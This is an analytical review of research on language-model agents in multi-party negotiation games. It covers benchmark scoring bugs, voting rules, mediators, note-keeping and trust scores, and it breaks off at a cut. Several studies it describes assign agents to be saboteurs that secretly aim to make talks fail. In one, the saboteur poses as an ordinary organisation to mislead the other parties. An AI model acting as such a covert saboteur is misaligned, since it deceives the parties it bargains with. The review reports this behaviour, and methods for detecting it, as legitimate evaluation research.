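*Cooperation, Competition, and Maliciousness* (Abdelnabi, Gomaa and colleagues, 2023) adapts an exercise for teaching negotiation into a game for language models. In one version, a company called Eventix wants to build a sports zone on the coast at Aberdeen. It negotiates with the ministry that would fund the project, neighbouring cities that fear losing tourists, an environmental group called the Green Alliance, the city's governor and the local workers' union. They have to settle the size of the government grant (four options), the location of the buildings (three), environmental protection (three), compensation for the cities (five) and hiring rules (four). A package is one option on each issue, so there are 720 possible packages.

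Each party has a minimum score and a private score sheet that gives points for every option, up to a total of 100. A party gets its minimum if the talks fail, so the minimum is its BATNA. Agents may talk about their priorities but not reveal their numbers. Eventix opens with its ideal package, and then each party speaks four times in random order, for 24 turns in all. An agent's prompt includes only the last six messages and the agent's plan from its previous turn.

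Eventix proposes the final package, and the program determines each party's vote from its score. The package passes if at least five of the six parties reach their minimum scores, including Eventix and the ministry, because both have a veto.

Package 1 in the table has a grant of £1.5 billion, a mix of onshore and offshore buildings, precautions to protect seals and whales, £200 million in compensation for the cities, and equal hiring of union and other workers. Eventix gets 29 points for the grant, 8 for the location, 7 for the environment, 10 for the compensation and 10 for the hiring rules, a total of 64. Package 2 is the same except that the project must improve the environment, not just protect it. Package 3 keeps that change and raises the grant to £2 billion and the compensation to £300 million.

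| Party | Minimum | Package 1 | Package 2 | Package 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eventix (veto) | 55 | 64 | 57 | 58 |
| Ministry (veto) | 65 | 76 | 81 | 58 |
| Neighbouring cities | 31 | 48 | 48 | 55 |
| Green Alliance | 50 | 47 | 77 | 77 |
| Governor | 30 | 62 | 54 | 62 |
| Workers' union | 50 | 71 | 71 | 79 |

Package 1 satisfies five parties and passes, but it is a false agreement because the Green Alliance would be better off with no deal. Package 2 satisfies all six parties. Package 3 also satisfies five, but it fails because the ministry, which has a veto, is below its minimum.

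Eventix gets ten bonus points if all the others agree, so package 2 is worth 67 points to it and package 1 only 64. But Eventix cannot see that the Green Alliance is three points short in package 1, so it has to infer from the talks that a concession on the environment would be worth making.

Abdelnabi and colleagues count 55 acceptable packages, of which 12 satisfy everyone. García and colleagues, who reran the game in 2025, count 77 after correcting what they describe as a bug. The published score sheets give 55 packages if Eventix must get its 55 points from the package itself, and 77 if the bonus for unanimity counts towards those points.

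A second reproduction found a more generous rule in the original scoring script. According to Carrasco Pollo, Kapetangeorgis and colleagues (2026), in *[Re] Benchmarking LLM Capabilities in Negotiation through Scoreable Games*, the script lowered Eventix's minimum by ten points whether or not all the other parties agreed. That would raise the number of acceptable packages on the same score sheets to 108. The script also used Eventix's last readable package if it couldn't read the final one. Both rules can turn failures into successes, so the original success rates may be too high.

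### The original results with GPT-4

With GPT-4 in all six roles, the final package passed in 81% of runs and satisfied all six parties in 33%. Abdelnabi and colleagues report 20 runs per experiment, but these percentages fit 17 and 7 out of 21. For 17 out of 21, the 95% confidence interval is about 60% to 92%.

A randomly chosen package would pass about 8% of the time. In a simple program without a language model, each party in turn changed the latest package, one issue at a time, until it met that party's minimum. Of the distinct packages this produced, 37% were acceptable and 28% satisfied everyone. GPT-4 was far ahead of the program on the five-party test but not on unanimity. In another of the researchers' games, the program beat GPT-4 on unanimity, 22% to 10%.

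GPT-4's success rate ranged from 15% to 81% across six versions of the prompt, which asked the agents to work through different steps before replying. The best version asked them to infer the other parties' preferences, choose a package and plan their next turn. Also asking them to calculate their scores for earlier packages and draft several candidates reduced success to 15%, because they then tended to choose packages that were good for themselves. The 81% probably overstates GPT-4's ability a little, because it is the best of six results on the same game.

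Unanimity became much rarer as the number of parties grew. GPT-4 satisfied everyone in 90% of runs with three parties, 81% with four, 66% with five and 33% with six. Raising the parties' minimum scores also made the game harder. The success rate on the five-party test fell to 65% when only 30 packages were acceptable and to 30% when only 17 were. One weak agent could also make the whole negotiation fail. When the older GPT-3.5 played Eventix and GPT-4 played the other roles, success fell to 50%. GPT-3.5 often proposed packages below Eventix's own minimum, which fail even if every other party accepts them.

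### Greedy parties and saboteurs

In the standard game, every agent is instructed to be open to any compromise that leaves it above its minimum. Abdelnabi and colleagues also ran versions in which some agents were told to maximize their score while still aiming for a deal. In other versions, one agent was a saboteur that scored 150 if the talks failed, more than any deal could give it. It was told to isolate one party by pushing for packages that party would oppose and others might support.

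| Variant | Final package passes | All six satisfied |
|---|---|---|
| All parties compromise | 81% | 33% |
| Governor and union greedy | 65% | 15% |
| Environmental group greedy | 57% | 30% |
| Eventix greedy | 27% | 9% |
| All parties greedy | 26% | 11% |
| Saboteur chooses its target | 63% | – |
| Saboteur has an assigned target | 58% | – |

A greedy Eventix did as much damage as six greedy parties, because only Eventix makes the final proposal. With about 20 runs per variant, the drop from 81% to 27% is clear, but the drop to 57% could be due to chance. In the saboteur runs, the package must satisfy all five other parties, whereas the standard game allows any one party without a veto to be left unsatisfied. This stricter test accounts for some of the apparent damage from sabotage.

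Greedy agents sometimes got what they wanted because the others gave in too easily. In one run with a greedy environmental group, GPT-4 as Eventix proposed a final package worth only 49 points to itself. According to the score sheets, the package meets the minimums of all five other parties, so the bonus would raise Eventix's score to 59. It is one of the 22 packages acceptable only if the bonus counts.

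### Three success rates from the same runs

García and colleagues replaced GPT-4 with models released in 2023 to 2025 and ran the game ten times with each. These are their five best models on the five-party test, apart from Llama 3.1 8B, which completed only nine runs:

| Model in all six roles | Final package passes | All six satisfied | Acceptable package at any point |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o Mini | 80% | 0% | 100% |
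| Llama 3.3 70B | 70% | 10% | 100% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 60% | 30% | 90% |
| Llama 3.0 70B | 40% | 10% | 90% |
| Phi-4 14B | 30% | 0% | 90% |

GPT-4o Mini's figures of 80%, 0% and 100% measure different outcomes of the same ten runs. Eventix proposes a package about six times in a run, and an acceptable package came up at least once in all ten runs (100%). The final package was acceptable in eight runs (80%), and in the other two the agents moved away from a package that would have passed. None of the eight acceptable final packages satisfied all six parties (0%). With Llama 3.3 70B, an acceptable package came up in all ten runs, the final package was acceptable in seven, and it satisfied all six parties in one.

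The agents can lose a good package because nothing marks it as good. No one votes before the end, and Eventix doesn't know the other parties' scores. A package drops out of the prompt after six messages unless an agent mentions it again or notes it in its plan. A trial vote after each proposal would probably narrow the gap between the first and last columns.

GPT-4o Mini reached agreement in eight of ten runs, but never unanimously. Each of the eight agreements left one party below its minimum, so all eight were false agreements, which the 80% agreement rate doesn't reflect. Ten runs are too few to show that the model can't reach unanimity, because zero out of ten is compatible with a true rate of up to about 28%.

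García and colleagues also argue that the game is almost zero-sum once the parties reach the acceptable packages, because 62 of the 77 are on the Pareto front, which means that no other package is better for one party without being worse for another. But the total score still varies. In their own figures, the average score per party ranges from 51.5 to 69.8 across acceptable packages, and package 2 above gives the six parties 20 points more in total than package 1. The parties therefore have something to gain from looking further, but the success rate doesn't measure that gain.

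It is also unclear how much the talks contribute, since García and colleagues found that Eventix did about as well without hearing from the other parties. Carrasco Pollo and colleagues found that models performed inconsistently across games, so the benchmark doesn't support a general ranking of negotiating skill. All five of its ready-made games are about construction projects.

### Who chooses the package

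The other five parties in the six-party game never vote, so the game cannot show whether agents fail to propose good deals or fail to accept them. *Vetoes and missed agreements in language-model bargaining* (Ali, 2026) separates these two failures by having three representatives cast real votes. One representative requests a plan, another chooses the only plan that goes to a vote, and any no vote leaves all three with their fallback payoffs.

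In one game the fallbacks were 41, 42 and 42. The second representative asked for a plan that would give the three parties 51, 58 and 60. The first instead offered one that would give them 77, 33 and 71, and the second voted no. From the votes alone, the second representative would seem to have blocked the deal, although it had asked for a plan that was better than the fallback for everyone.

This happened in most of the 60 games that Ali ran with Qwen3-Next-80B, a model from Alibaba. The representative that stood to lose always requested a plan from which all three would gain, but only six games ended in such a plan. That rose to 31 when Ali showed the proposer how many groups would gain under each plan, a number it could have worked out from the payoffs it already had. Two of the four plans in each game benefited everyone, so a proposer that picked at random would have offered such a plan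 half the time. The model did far worse than random without the numbers and about as well with them. Putting the representative's request straight to a vote would have offered a plan that benefited everyone in all 60 games.

The voters approved all 37 offers from which everyone gained. In the 83 offers where a representative would have lost points, that representative voted against the offer. In this setting the missed agreements therefore came entirely from the choice of proposal, which only Eventix makes in the six-party game.

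An earlier experiment by Ali with GPT-4.1 compared voting rules in games where the parties' interests conflicted. Under majority rule, 15 of 24 offers passed (63%), but each left one of the three parties worse off than no deal. Under unanimity, only two passed (8%), and both benefited everyone. The higher agreement rate under majority rule therefore did not mean better deals. The five-of-six rule can also pass deals that leave a party worse off, although the two vetoes limit this.

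### Instructions to cooperate

The success rates in the six-party game also depend on the instruction to compromise. Jiang and Akçakır (2025), in *Explicit Cooperation Shapes Human-Like Multi-Agent LLM Negotiation*, tested such instructions by having language models play roles in negotiations where each party had a best alternative to a negotiated agreement (BATNA). They explicitly told only some of the agents to cooperate. In further conditions, they gave agents personality traits, such as agreeableness, to see whether these would encourage cooperation indirectly.

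Agents without the instruction succeeded 50 to 80% less often than instructed ones, and 50 to 60% less often than people in earlier studies. Agreeableness had a marginal effect and the other traits had no systematic effect. The published account is a one-page abstract that omits the models' names, the number of episodes, and whether the differences are relative or in percentage points. If instructed agents succeeded in 90% of episodes, a relative drop of 50 to 80% would leave 18 to 45%, and a drop of 50 to 80 points would leave 10 to 40%. Either way the effect is large. The comparison with people is weaker because they took part in separate studies.

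The six-party game gave a similar result. Success fell from 81% to 26% when all six agents were instructed to maximise their own scores instead of to compromise. This differs from just removing the instruction to cooperate, since an agent without that instruction is not necessarily greedy.

An agent that accepts anything above its minimum will reach more deals, but its principal usually wants more than the minimum, so instructing agents to cooperate is not always the right choice. A study that reports a high agreement rate should also print the agents' instructions, because a company that tells its agents to bargain hard will probably see a much lower rate.

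### What a mediator adds

Another way to help the parties agree is to add a mediator, an agent with no stake in the outcome. In *ProMediate*, Liu, Sarrafzadeh and colleagues (2025) tested this on six teaching cases from Harvard Law School's Program on Negotiation, such as a contract between a drug company and a health insurer. Claude Sonnet 4 played the human parties, each with a ranking of the options on every topic. GPT-4.1 played the mediator in the main experiment.

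The mediator follows the conversation and decides at each turn whether to speak. If it does, the other parties skip that turn. The researchers compared two designs. The generic mediator uses two simple prompts, one for when to speak and one for what to write. The social mediator first looks for four kinds of trouble: conflicting views of the facts, negative emotions, faulty reasoning and poor communication. It then rates how urgent the trouble is. If the rating exceeds a threshold, it drafts three strategies, scores them and speaks using the best one.

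The study measures consensus rather than an agreement rate because these negotiations have no vote or final package. After each message, GPT-4.1 identifies the speaker's position on every topic mentioned. It then scores how much each pair of parties agrees, from 0 to 1, on five aspects such as shared goals and acceptance of the terms. The group's consensus is the average over all pairs. The main result is the change in consensus, calculated as the average over the last ten turns minus the average over the first ten.

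| How the parties behave | No mediator | Generic mediator | Social mediator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accommodating | +18.74 | +20.13 | +22.59 |
| Avoiding difficult topics | +17.49 | +14.31 | +13.25 |
| No assigned style | +11.36 | +10.93 | +11.39 |
| Competing | +6.83 | +7.01 | +10.65 |

The consensus figures are in percentage points, averaged over 30 conversations each. The headline result is that the social mediator raised consensus by 3.6 points more than the generic one when the parties were competing. It also reacted faster after a drop in consensus, in 3.7 seconds instead of 16.0. But the generic mediator was hardly better than none. The social mediator did about 3.8 points better than no mediator with competing parties and with accommodating ones. With parties that avoided difficult topics, both mediators did worse than none, the social one by 4.2 points. Averaged over the four styles,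 consensus rose by 14.5 points with the social mediator and 13.6 with no mediator.

A rise of 10.65 points is also hard to interpret. It could take a group from 0.50 to about 0.61 on the consensus scale, but there is no evidence on whether the parties would then sign an agreement. The scale is only moderately reliable. When people judged which of two conversation excerpts showed a group closer to consensus, their agreement with the model was 0.63. High ratings for a mediator's skill didn't predict a faster rise in consensus after it spoke (correlation 0.01). Liu and colleagues suggest that good mediation can lower consensus for a while by bringing hidden disagreements into the open.

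### Simulated mediation of real disputes

Chen, Li and colleagues, in *Simulating Dispute Mediation with LLM-Based Agents for Legal Research*, do ask the parties whether they accept. Their system, AgentMediation, uses 330 civil disputes with two to six parties each, from a database published by China's Supreme People's Court. A simulated mediation has five stages:

1. The system gives the mediator and the parties a summary of the dispute.
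2. The parties and the mediator introduce themselves, and the parties state their claims.
3. The mediator receives the established facts and proposes a solution, with the points in dispute and the relevant laws.
4. The parties and the mediator discuss the proposal for up to five rounds.
5. The mediator writes a final solution, and each party answers accept, uncertain or reject.

The mediation succeeds only if every party accepts. With DeepSeek-V3 in all roles and no assigned behaviour, it succeeded in 82% of cases. The researchers then assigned one of five standard styles of handling conflict to one party or to all of them.

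| Style | One party has it | All parties have it |
|---|---|---|
| Compromising | 95% | 99% |
| Collaborating | 93% | 99% |
| Accommodating | 88% | 97% |
| Avoiding | 54% | 37% |
| Competing | 29% | 11% |

Having just one party with a competing style reduced success from 82% to 29%, so the style assigned in the prompt again mattered more than almost anything else the researchers varied. When every party was accommodating, 97% of cases succeeded, but average satisfaction was slightly lower than with no assigned style (53.4 against 54.8 out of 100).

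Chen and colleagues checked with legal experts how realistic the simulations were. Because real mediation is confidential, the experts reconstructed 20 mediations from the case descriptions. Experts then compared these with the simulated versions and saw no difference on most of 18 aspects. The simulations therefore resemble what experts would write, but angry parties may behave differently.

The study has no condition without a mediator, so the 82% is not evidence that a mediator helps. The disputes may also be easier than average, because the researchers took the mediator's facts from court records of how each case was resolved. Those records probably leave out cases that mediators failed to settle, and they may give the mediator hints about what worked.

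### Binding commitments instead of one final deal

All these simulations build up to a single package or solution, but many real negotiations consist of a series of smaller deals. At a climate conference, for example, countries make deals in pairs and small groups, and each deal limits what they can offer next. *A Benchmark for Multi-Party Negotiation Games from Real Negotiation Data* (Benac, Ma and colleagues, 2026) models this process. At each turn, one party chooses a partner and proposes actions that the two would commit to. If the partner accepts, neither party can withdraw its commitments. The parties receive their payoffs only at the end, based on which goals the commitments have met.

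Suppose a goal worth 8 to country X requires one action each from X, Y and Z, and has no value until all three have committed. X's action also loses it 3 on another goal. If X and Y agree to act first and Z then refuses, X has lost 3 and cannot take its action back. In the six-party game X would have lost nothing, because no part of a package takes effect until the whole package passes. When each step is binding, the order of the deals and the choice of partner become part of the strategy.

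The real data are position papers from a climate negotiation exercise in which participants played countries. GPT-5.2 turned the papers into five games by extracting what each country most wanted to secure and to avoid. These games are more realistic than ones with invented payoffs, but they aren't based on an actual negotiation.

Benac and colleagues measure success by adding up all the parties' payoffs and subtracting what the parties would have got by acting alone, rather than by counting agreements. A method that closes many bad deals therefore gets a negative score despite its high agreement rate. The score can still be positive when one of the parties loses.

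Benac and colleagues tested programs rather than language model agents. The programs know every party's preferences and differ in how they value a partly completed set of commitments. On the five climate games, a program that expects others to carry out credible threats gained 26.6 points over no negotiation, and one that looks only at the immediate payoff gained 18.9. A program that assumes good outcomes will happen anyway lost 82.7. With only five games, the difference between the first two is too small to show which is better.

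The ranking changed with the type of game. The program that came last on the climate games came first in larger invented games where the parties' interests conflicted and most goals were harmful to them. On another set of games, two methods that learned from practice games did about 45 points worse than no negotiation. Negotiating can therefore produce a worse result than not negotiating, even with full information. Language model agents would face a harder problem, because they would have to infer the other parties' preferences from conversation.

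## Notes and trust scores that agents carry through the talks

Agents that bargain in conversation have to keep track of who has conceded what and whom to believe. Because a model's prompt is its only record, the researcher decides what the model carries forward. Two studies from 2026 varied this, one by having agents keep notes during a single negotiation and the other by having them carry trust scores from each negotiation to the next.

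### Five parties and a regulation

Andric modelled the talks on negotiated rulemaking, a US government procedure in which a committee of regulated firms, trade associations, citizen groups and agency staff negotiates a rule before the agency proposes it (Coglianese 1997, *Assessing Consensus*). If the committee reaches consensus, the agency typically adopts the result as its proposed rule and then takes public comments as usual.

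In the first simulated scenario, a financial regulator, two banks, a trade association and a public-interest group negotiate limits on banks' trading. The second scenario is the same except that the industry presents a united front. In the third, an electricity authority and four other parties decide who loses power first in an emergency.

Each episode lasts up to 15 turns. On its turn, an agent supports, opposes, concedes, makes a counter-offer or leaves, and gives a short reason. Its prompt contains its ranked goals, the demands it must not give up, and the last five turns. Every prompt also states that after the final turn the authority will decide any unresolved issues "based on positions taken". The agents have no numerical payoffs, so they have no BATNA (best alternative to a negotiated agreement) and there is no surplus to measure.

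A program labels the outcome based on the last ten turns. An episode is a compromise if at least three of these turns are concessions and they come from at least two agents. It is a consensus if at least eight are concessions or statements of support and the last full round contains only these. If neither applies, the authority decides and the episode counts as ending without agreement.

Andric ran four models in three conditions, with 15 episodes per scenario. The first condition had no notes. The second turned on the model's built-in reasoning mode, which GPT-4.1 lacks. In the third, the agent kept a private notebook with five fields: its own concessions, the others' concessions, the current state of the talks, its assessment of the other parties, and the open issues. The agent rewrote each field in at most five sentences before each action.

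| Model | Agreements without notes | With built-in reasoning | With the notebook |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 0 of 45 | 0 of 45 | 43 of 45 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0 of 45 | 0 of 45 | 41 of 45 |
| GPT-4.1 | 1 of 45 | – | 32 of 45 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 45 | 0 of 45 | 25 of 45 |
| All models | 1 of 180 | 0 of 135 | 141 of 180 |

Without the notebook, 314 of 315 episodes ended with no agreement. With it, the agents agreed in 78%.

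Reasoning did change how some agents bargained. GPT-5.2 with reasoning made a counter-offer on every turn in every scenario. DeepSeek with reasoning varied more. Its 15 episodes in the electricity scenario followed 15 different paths, and in 14 of them at least one party softened after first resisting. But in the final turns of all 15, one party still rejected another's core demand, usually the utilities' demand to recover their costs. A researcher who checked only whether the transcripts varied would have approved DeepSeek despite this shared outcome.

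When Andric gave DeepSeek more room to write, the number of episodes with reasoning that ended in agreement rose from zero to two of 45, still far below the 41 of 45 with the notebook.

### What the notebook adds

The notebook gives an agent more text to write, a memory that outlasts the five visible turns, a pause to think, and a list of relevant facts. Any of these could explain the result, so a set of control experiments added them one at a time.

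Agents without notes had a limit of 384 tokens (word fragments) per turn, against 1,024 with the notebook. With the limit raised to 1,024, Gemini and DeepSeek agents without notes still reached no agreements in 90 episodes. Three alternative notebooks also produced no agreements in 60 episodes. They had five fields too, but for general information, process notes or the form of messages.

In another control, the agents could think privately without any fields to fill in. All 15 episodes failed, and 209 of the 225 turns were counter-offers. Changing the randomness of the model's replies made no difference in any condition.

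In the last of these controls, a program added a summary to every prompt showing how far each party had softened its position and how many turns remained. The agents could read the summary but not write to it. All 15 episodes failed, and every turn was a counter-offer. Andric concludes that agents must write the record of the negotiation themselves, not just read it.

That conclusion is stronger than this control can support. The digest covered only two kinds of fact, while the notebook also had fields for the open issues and for an assessment of the other parties. An agent that lists the open issues may notice that few remain. If nobody has softened, agents learn that from a digest of softening, which gives them little reason to go first. A fairer test would copy one agent's full notebook into the prompt of another agent in the same position. The free-form and digest controls also used only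 one small model, Gemini, in one scenario.

The notebook's wording might also raise the score, because two of its fields are for recording concessions, which the program counts. Andric removed that vocabulary but kept the structure, and all ten episodes still ended in compromise. So the wording isn't the whole explanation, although keeping notes on who has given what may still steer agents towards giving something.

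### Scripted agents under the same rules

If no agent could reach agreement under these rules without a notebook, we could learn nothing about the models from their failures, only about the rules. To check this, Andric replaced the language models with short programs that choose among the same actions.

The most successful program concedes more readily as time runs out. On turn *t* of *T*, it concedes with probability (*t*/*T*)^β, where each agent draws its own β between 0.5 and 3. An agent with β = 1 that speaks on turns 3, 8 and 13 of 15 concedes with probability 20%, 53% and 87%. With β = 3, the probabilities drop to about 1%, 15% and 65%. The program also switches to support once it has softened twice and seen two others soften.

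| Program | Agreements in 15 episodes |
|---|---|
| Concedes with time | 14 |
| Concedes with time, with 10% random actions | 13 |
| Mixture of all the programs except the hardliner | 13 |
| Supports once it has seen enough softening from others | 7 |
| Concedes only after someone else has | 0 |
| Always makes a counter-offer | 0 |

The two programs at the bottom fail in the same ways as the models. GPT-5.2 with reasoning behaves like the program that always makes a counter-offer. DeepSeek with reasoning looks more like the program that waits for others, since it softens its position in many episodes but never settles. The models don't seem to respond to a near deadline by conceding first.

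These programs show that agreement is possible under the rules, but not that a sensible party would want it. They have no goals or red lines, so they lose nothing by conceding, and 14 agreements in 15 is unsurprising for software written to concede.

### A test that fails in both directions

Andric wanted to know whether the models could stand in for people but had no human data for these scenarios, so the study uses a weaker test that needs only a rough idea of how people behave. Negotiations between people do not all end the same way in any documented multi-party setting, so a model fails the test if nearly all its episodes end alike, whether in success or failure.

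To allow for chance, the test uses the lower end of the Wilson interval for the failure rate, which is 80% when all 15 episodes in a group fail. Pooling the 135 episodes with reasoning raises this lower bound to 97%. For comparison, Andric cites an average rejection rate of about 16% in ultimatum games with people, and full consensus in about a third of real negotiated rulemakings.

The notebook has the opposite problem, because agents that use it compromise too often. With Gemini, 42 of 45 episodes ended in compromise, and the lower confidence bound on that rate is 82%. Andric therefore presents the notebook as proof that the agents can agree, and does not claim that it makes them realistic.

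This verdict on the notebook depends on the model. DeepSeek's 37 compromises in 45 give a lower bound of only 69% on its compromise rate. GPT-5.2 agreed in 12 of 30 episodes (40%) in the two financial scenarios, which is close to the one-third rate for real rulemakings. GPT-5.2 with a notebook might therefore pass this test, although very different behaviour could easily produce a similar average.

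The one-third figure is also a loose comparison. Coglianese explains that US law defines consensus in these committees as unanimous agreement, unless the members unanimously choose a lower standard. In the simulation, three concessions from two of the five parties are enough for a compromise, even if the other three still object. Some of the notebook's 141 agreements would not count as consensus in a real committee.

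### Whether holding out was a mistake

The most serious objection is that an agent loses nothing by refusing to concede, because the authority settles whatever is left without penalizing anyone. Under the prompt, that decision also depends on the positions the parties have taken. An agent could reasonably read this as advice to keep its demands on the record until the end, which is what GPT-5.2 did. Real parties have more reason to settle. Supporters of negotiated rulemaking promote it as a way to save time and avoid lawsuits, but the simulated parties face neither delays nor lawsuits.

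Andric answers that DeepSeek's agents explored and softened their positions, which agents planning to hold out would not do, and that agents given a notebook settled under the same deadline. So the deadline doesn't force agents to hold out, but without payoffs nobody can tell whether those that settled did better than those that waited. Two variants of the first scenario, one with a clearer fallback authority and one with a hardline party, produced the same pattern. The most informative change would be to remove the authority or attach a penalty to its decision, but no variant did either.

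The evidence favours Andric against another objection, that the definition of agreement is too strict. Under that definition, support counts only towards consensus, and an agent that accepts nine tenths of a proposal in a counter-offer counts as resisting. DeepSeek's agents in the electricity scenario made 41 statements of support and 8 concessions across all 15 episodes, while a compromise requires three concessions per episode. But the order of the conditions stayed the same under nine combinations of looser and stricter thresholds, and the agents were still disputing demands in the final turns, which shows that the failures to agree were real.

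The study also covers a single protocol, with the same five roles, five actions and labelling program in all three scenarios. The size of the effect probably depends on these choices, and the result may not hold where agents exchange numerical offers or vote on complete packages.

### Meeting the same parties twenty times

The trust study by Sarker and colleagues has payoffs and a voting rule that requires four of five votes to pass a package. One of the parties secretly wants the talks to fail. The main experiments use only Gemini-2.5-Flash and Grok-4.1-Fast with reasoning. In the baseline, these models accepted no deals below their BATNAs but left plenty of room for improvement.

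This saboteur is instructed to pose as an ordinary organisation with plausible demands. Some of the honest parties are hard bargainers that hold out for more than an acceptable deal. The others are pragmatic and accept any deal that clears their BATNA and includes one or two of their priorities. One test group had two hard bargainers and two pragmatic parties, and another had one hard bargainer and three pragmatic ones.

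Each of the 20 episodes in a series has a different set of preferences. Agents carry no transcripts from one episode to the next, only a private trust score between 0 and 1 for each of the other four agents. All scores start at 0.5, and each agent updates its scores after every episode using the public record.

These trust scores are useful because of the voting rule. A package can pass with one no vote but not two, so if the saboteur always votes no, every honest party must accept for a deal to pass. A hard bargainer that rejects a good package in the hope of a better one then blocks the deal, usually without realising it.

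### Three ways to score trust

Sarker and colleagues compared three methods, which leave more and more of the judgement to the model.

The first comes from Jøsang and Ismail (2002), in *The Beta Reputation System*, who designed it for online commerce. After each episode, the model only counts. For each counterpart, it reports the number *P* of positive events, such as accepting an offer that meets the party's own stated conditions, and the number *N* of negative events, such as raising a new objection once the old one has been met. Rejecting an offer is not negative in itself. A program then updates two running totals, *g* for good evidence and *b* for bad:

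*g*(new) = 0.9 × *g*(old) + *P*/(*P* + *N*)

*b*(new) = 0.9 × *b*(old) + *N*/(*P* + *N*)

trust = (*g*(new) + 1) / (*g*(new) + *b*(new) + 2)

The factor 0.9 gives older evidence less weight. The 1 and the 2 come from a Bayesian estimate that treats every level of reliability as equally likely before any evidence. Trust is the average reliability under the updated probabilities, so it starts at 1/2.

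If a party makes three positive moves and one negative one in its first episode, then *g* = 0.75 and *b* = 0.25, and trust rises to 1.75/3 = 0.58. In the second episode it makes two negative moves and no positive ones. This gives *g* = 0.9 × 0.75 = 0.675 and *b* = 0.9 × 0.25 + 1 = 1.225, so trust falls to 1.675/3.9 = 0.43.

Each episode adds at most one unit of evidence, however many events the model counts, so a talkative party can't earn a high score in one meeting. In the original system, seven good events and one bad one give a score of 8/10 = 0.8. In this version, the same eight events in a single episode give 1.875/3, or about 0.63.

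The second method is a rubric. The model calculates five measures for each counterpart:

- how often its no vote was decisive when a package failed by one vote
- how much support its own proposals got
- how often it rejected a package that most others accepted
- how often its own proposals failed by one vote
- how often its votes contradicted its stated priorities

The model chooses how to weight the factors and combines them into an obstruction score. The new trust score is 0.7 times the old one plus 0.3 times (1 − obstruction). If a party has a trust score of 0.5 and an obstruction score of 0.9, its trust score drops to 0.38.

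In the third method, which is free-form, the model uses its own criteria to score a party's trustworthiness for the episode, then averages that score with the old one in the same way.

### Finding the saboteur without reaching a deal

The agents found the saboteur quickly. Sarker and colleagues count a detection when an agent trusts the saboteur less than every honest party, which would happen a quarter of the time by chance. In the group with two hard bargainers, detection rates reached 82.5% to 100% by the fifth episode with all three scoring methods. Over the whole series, free-form scoring was the best method for Gemini (about 98%) and the worst for Grok (75% to 89%), while the rubric was the reverse. The beta method stayed above 89% for both models in the group with two hard bargainers.

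In free-form scoring, the models gave roughly three quarters of the weight to consistency and willingness to compromise, and at most 3.3% to obstruction. The saboteur could exploit this because always saying no is consistent. Hard bargainers running on Grok gave the saboteur an average trust score of 0.56, compared with 0.31 from the pragmatic parties. In their private reasoning, the hard bargainers often described its constant rejections as reliable.

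Having the scores did little by itself. In one version, the agents saw their scores and a short definition of trust. In another they also got guidance on using them. It told voters, among other things, that an acceptable deal from a trusted party is probably near the best available, and that waiting for a party that keeps blocking may lose more than settling with the others. Proposers were to count the votes they could expect and satisfy everyone except the party they would never win over. These are the agreement rates, with the range across the three scoring methods:

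| Model and group | No scores | Scores only | Scores and guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok, two hard bargainers | 41.5% | 41.0–46.5% | 50.5–53.5% |
| Grok, one hard bargainer | 45.5% | 35.5–45.0% | 58.0–68.5% |
| Gemini, two hard bargainers | 47.0% | 47.0–53.0% | 45.0–50.5% |
| Gemini, one hard bargainer | 36.5% | 43.0–48.5% | 42.5–52.5% |

With scores alone, agreement never rose significantly above the rate without scores. With guidance, it rose by up to 23 percentage points for Grok. The extra deals were good for the honest parties, whose average gain over their BATNAs rose from 5.9 to 8.5 points per episode in the group with one hard bargainer. Gemini's agreement rate rose by at most 16 percentage points, although its free-form scores were more accurate than Grok's.

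The guidance is partly advice on how to bargain, so it might help even when the scores are meaningless. To test this, the researchers fixed every score at 0.5 or drew it at random. Fixed scores lowered agreement by about 5 points in three of the four comparisons. Random scores changed it by between −3 and +10 points, and none of these changes was significant. The +10 came from Grok in the group with one hard bargainer, where free-form scores raised agreement by 23 points. In this most favourable case, the information in the scores accounted for about 13 points, and the rest of the gain may come from the guidance or from chance.

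### Replaying the same scores

Guidance could raise agreement in two ways. Agents might use their scores better, or they might form better scores because the guidance changes how the talks go. Sarker and colleagues separated the two with a replay. They took the scores that agents had formed without guidance, episode by episode, and gave them to agents that did have guidance. Any gain over the unguided agents must come from using the same scores differently. These are Grok's agreement rates in the group with one hard bargainer:

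| Scoring method | Scores only | Same scores, with guidance | Guidance throughout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beta method | 35.5% | 66.0% | 68.5% |
| Rubric | 37.0% | 65.0% | 58.0% |
| Free-form | 45.0% | 61.5% | 68.5% |

With identical scores, guidance raised agreement by 30.5, 28.0 and 16.5 points. Letting agents form their own scores under guidance changed agreement by a further −7 to +7 points, which could be due to chance. Almost all of the gain therefore came from using the scores.

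The researchers call the unused value the trust-agreement gap. It is the difference between the highest agreement rate a model could reach with its scores under any instructions and the rate it does reach. Nobody can try every instruction, but if a new instruction raises the rate, the gap is at least as large as that increase. For the beta method, the gap is at least 30.5 percentage points, or 47% of the episodes that had failed.

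That figure somewhat exaggerates the benefit of trust scores, because scores without guidance may have reduced agreement. Agents with unguided beta scores agreed in 35.5% of episodes, ten points less often than agents with no scores. Compared with having no scores, the replayed scores raised agreement by 20.5 points with the beta method, 19.5 with the rubric and 16.0 with free-form scoring. In the group with two hard bargainers, the replay raised agreement by only 3.5 to 8 points over scores alone, which could be chance. The replay used only Grok, so it doesn't show why Gemini gained so little.

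In the group with two hard bargainers, about 90% of Gemini's failed episodes with trust scores included a near miss, in which a package good for every honest party failed because one hard bargainer voted no along with the saboteur. For Grok the figure was up to 48%. In their private reasoning, these holdouts usually distrusted the saboteur, but they recognised in only 0.8% of cases that its no vote made their own decisive. Gemini ignored or overrode its trust scores in 74% to 94% of these votes, and Grok in 10% to 16%.

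Grok agents with a starting trust of 0.1 detected the saboteur 14 percentage points more often than those with 0.9, but the two groups reached agreement at about the same rate (51.5% and 53.5%).

The design probably favours guidance, however. The hard bargainers are told to let only evidence about the other parties persuade them to settle, and the guidance explains how to read the trust scores as such evidence. An agent with a more ordinary reluctance to settle might gain less. The saboteur also keeps one identity and one aim for all 20 episodes. Jøsang and Ismail warned that a dishonest trader can change its name to escape a bad record, or build a good record and then exploit it. They describe three men who tried to sell a fake painting on eBay for $135,805. Two of them had good ratings, earned partly through honest sales and partly by praising each other. A saboteur that cooperated in the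 small deals and blocked the large one would be a harder test of all three methods.

### Information and what agents do with it

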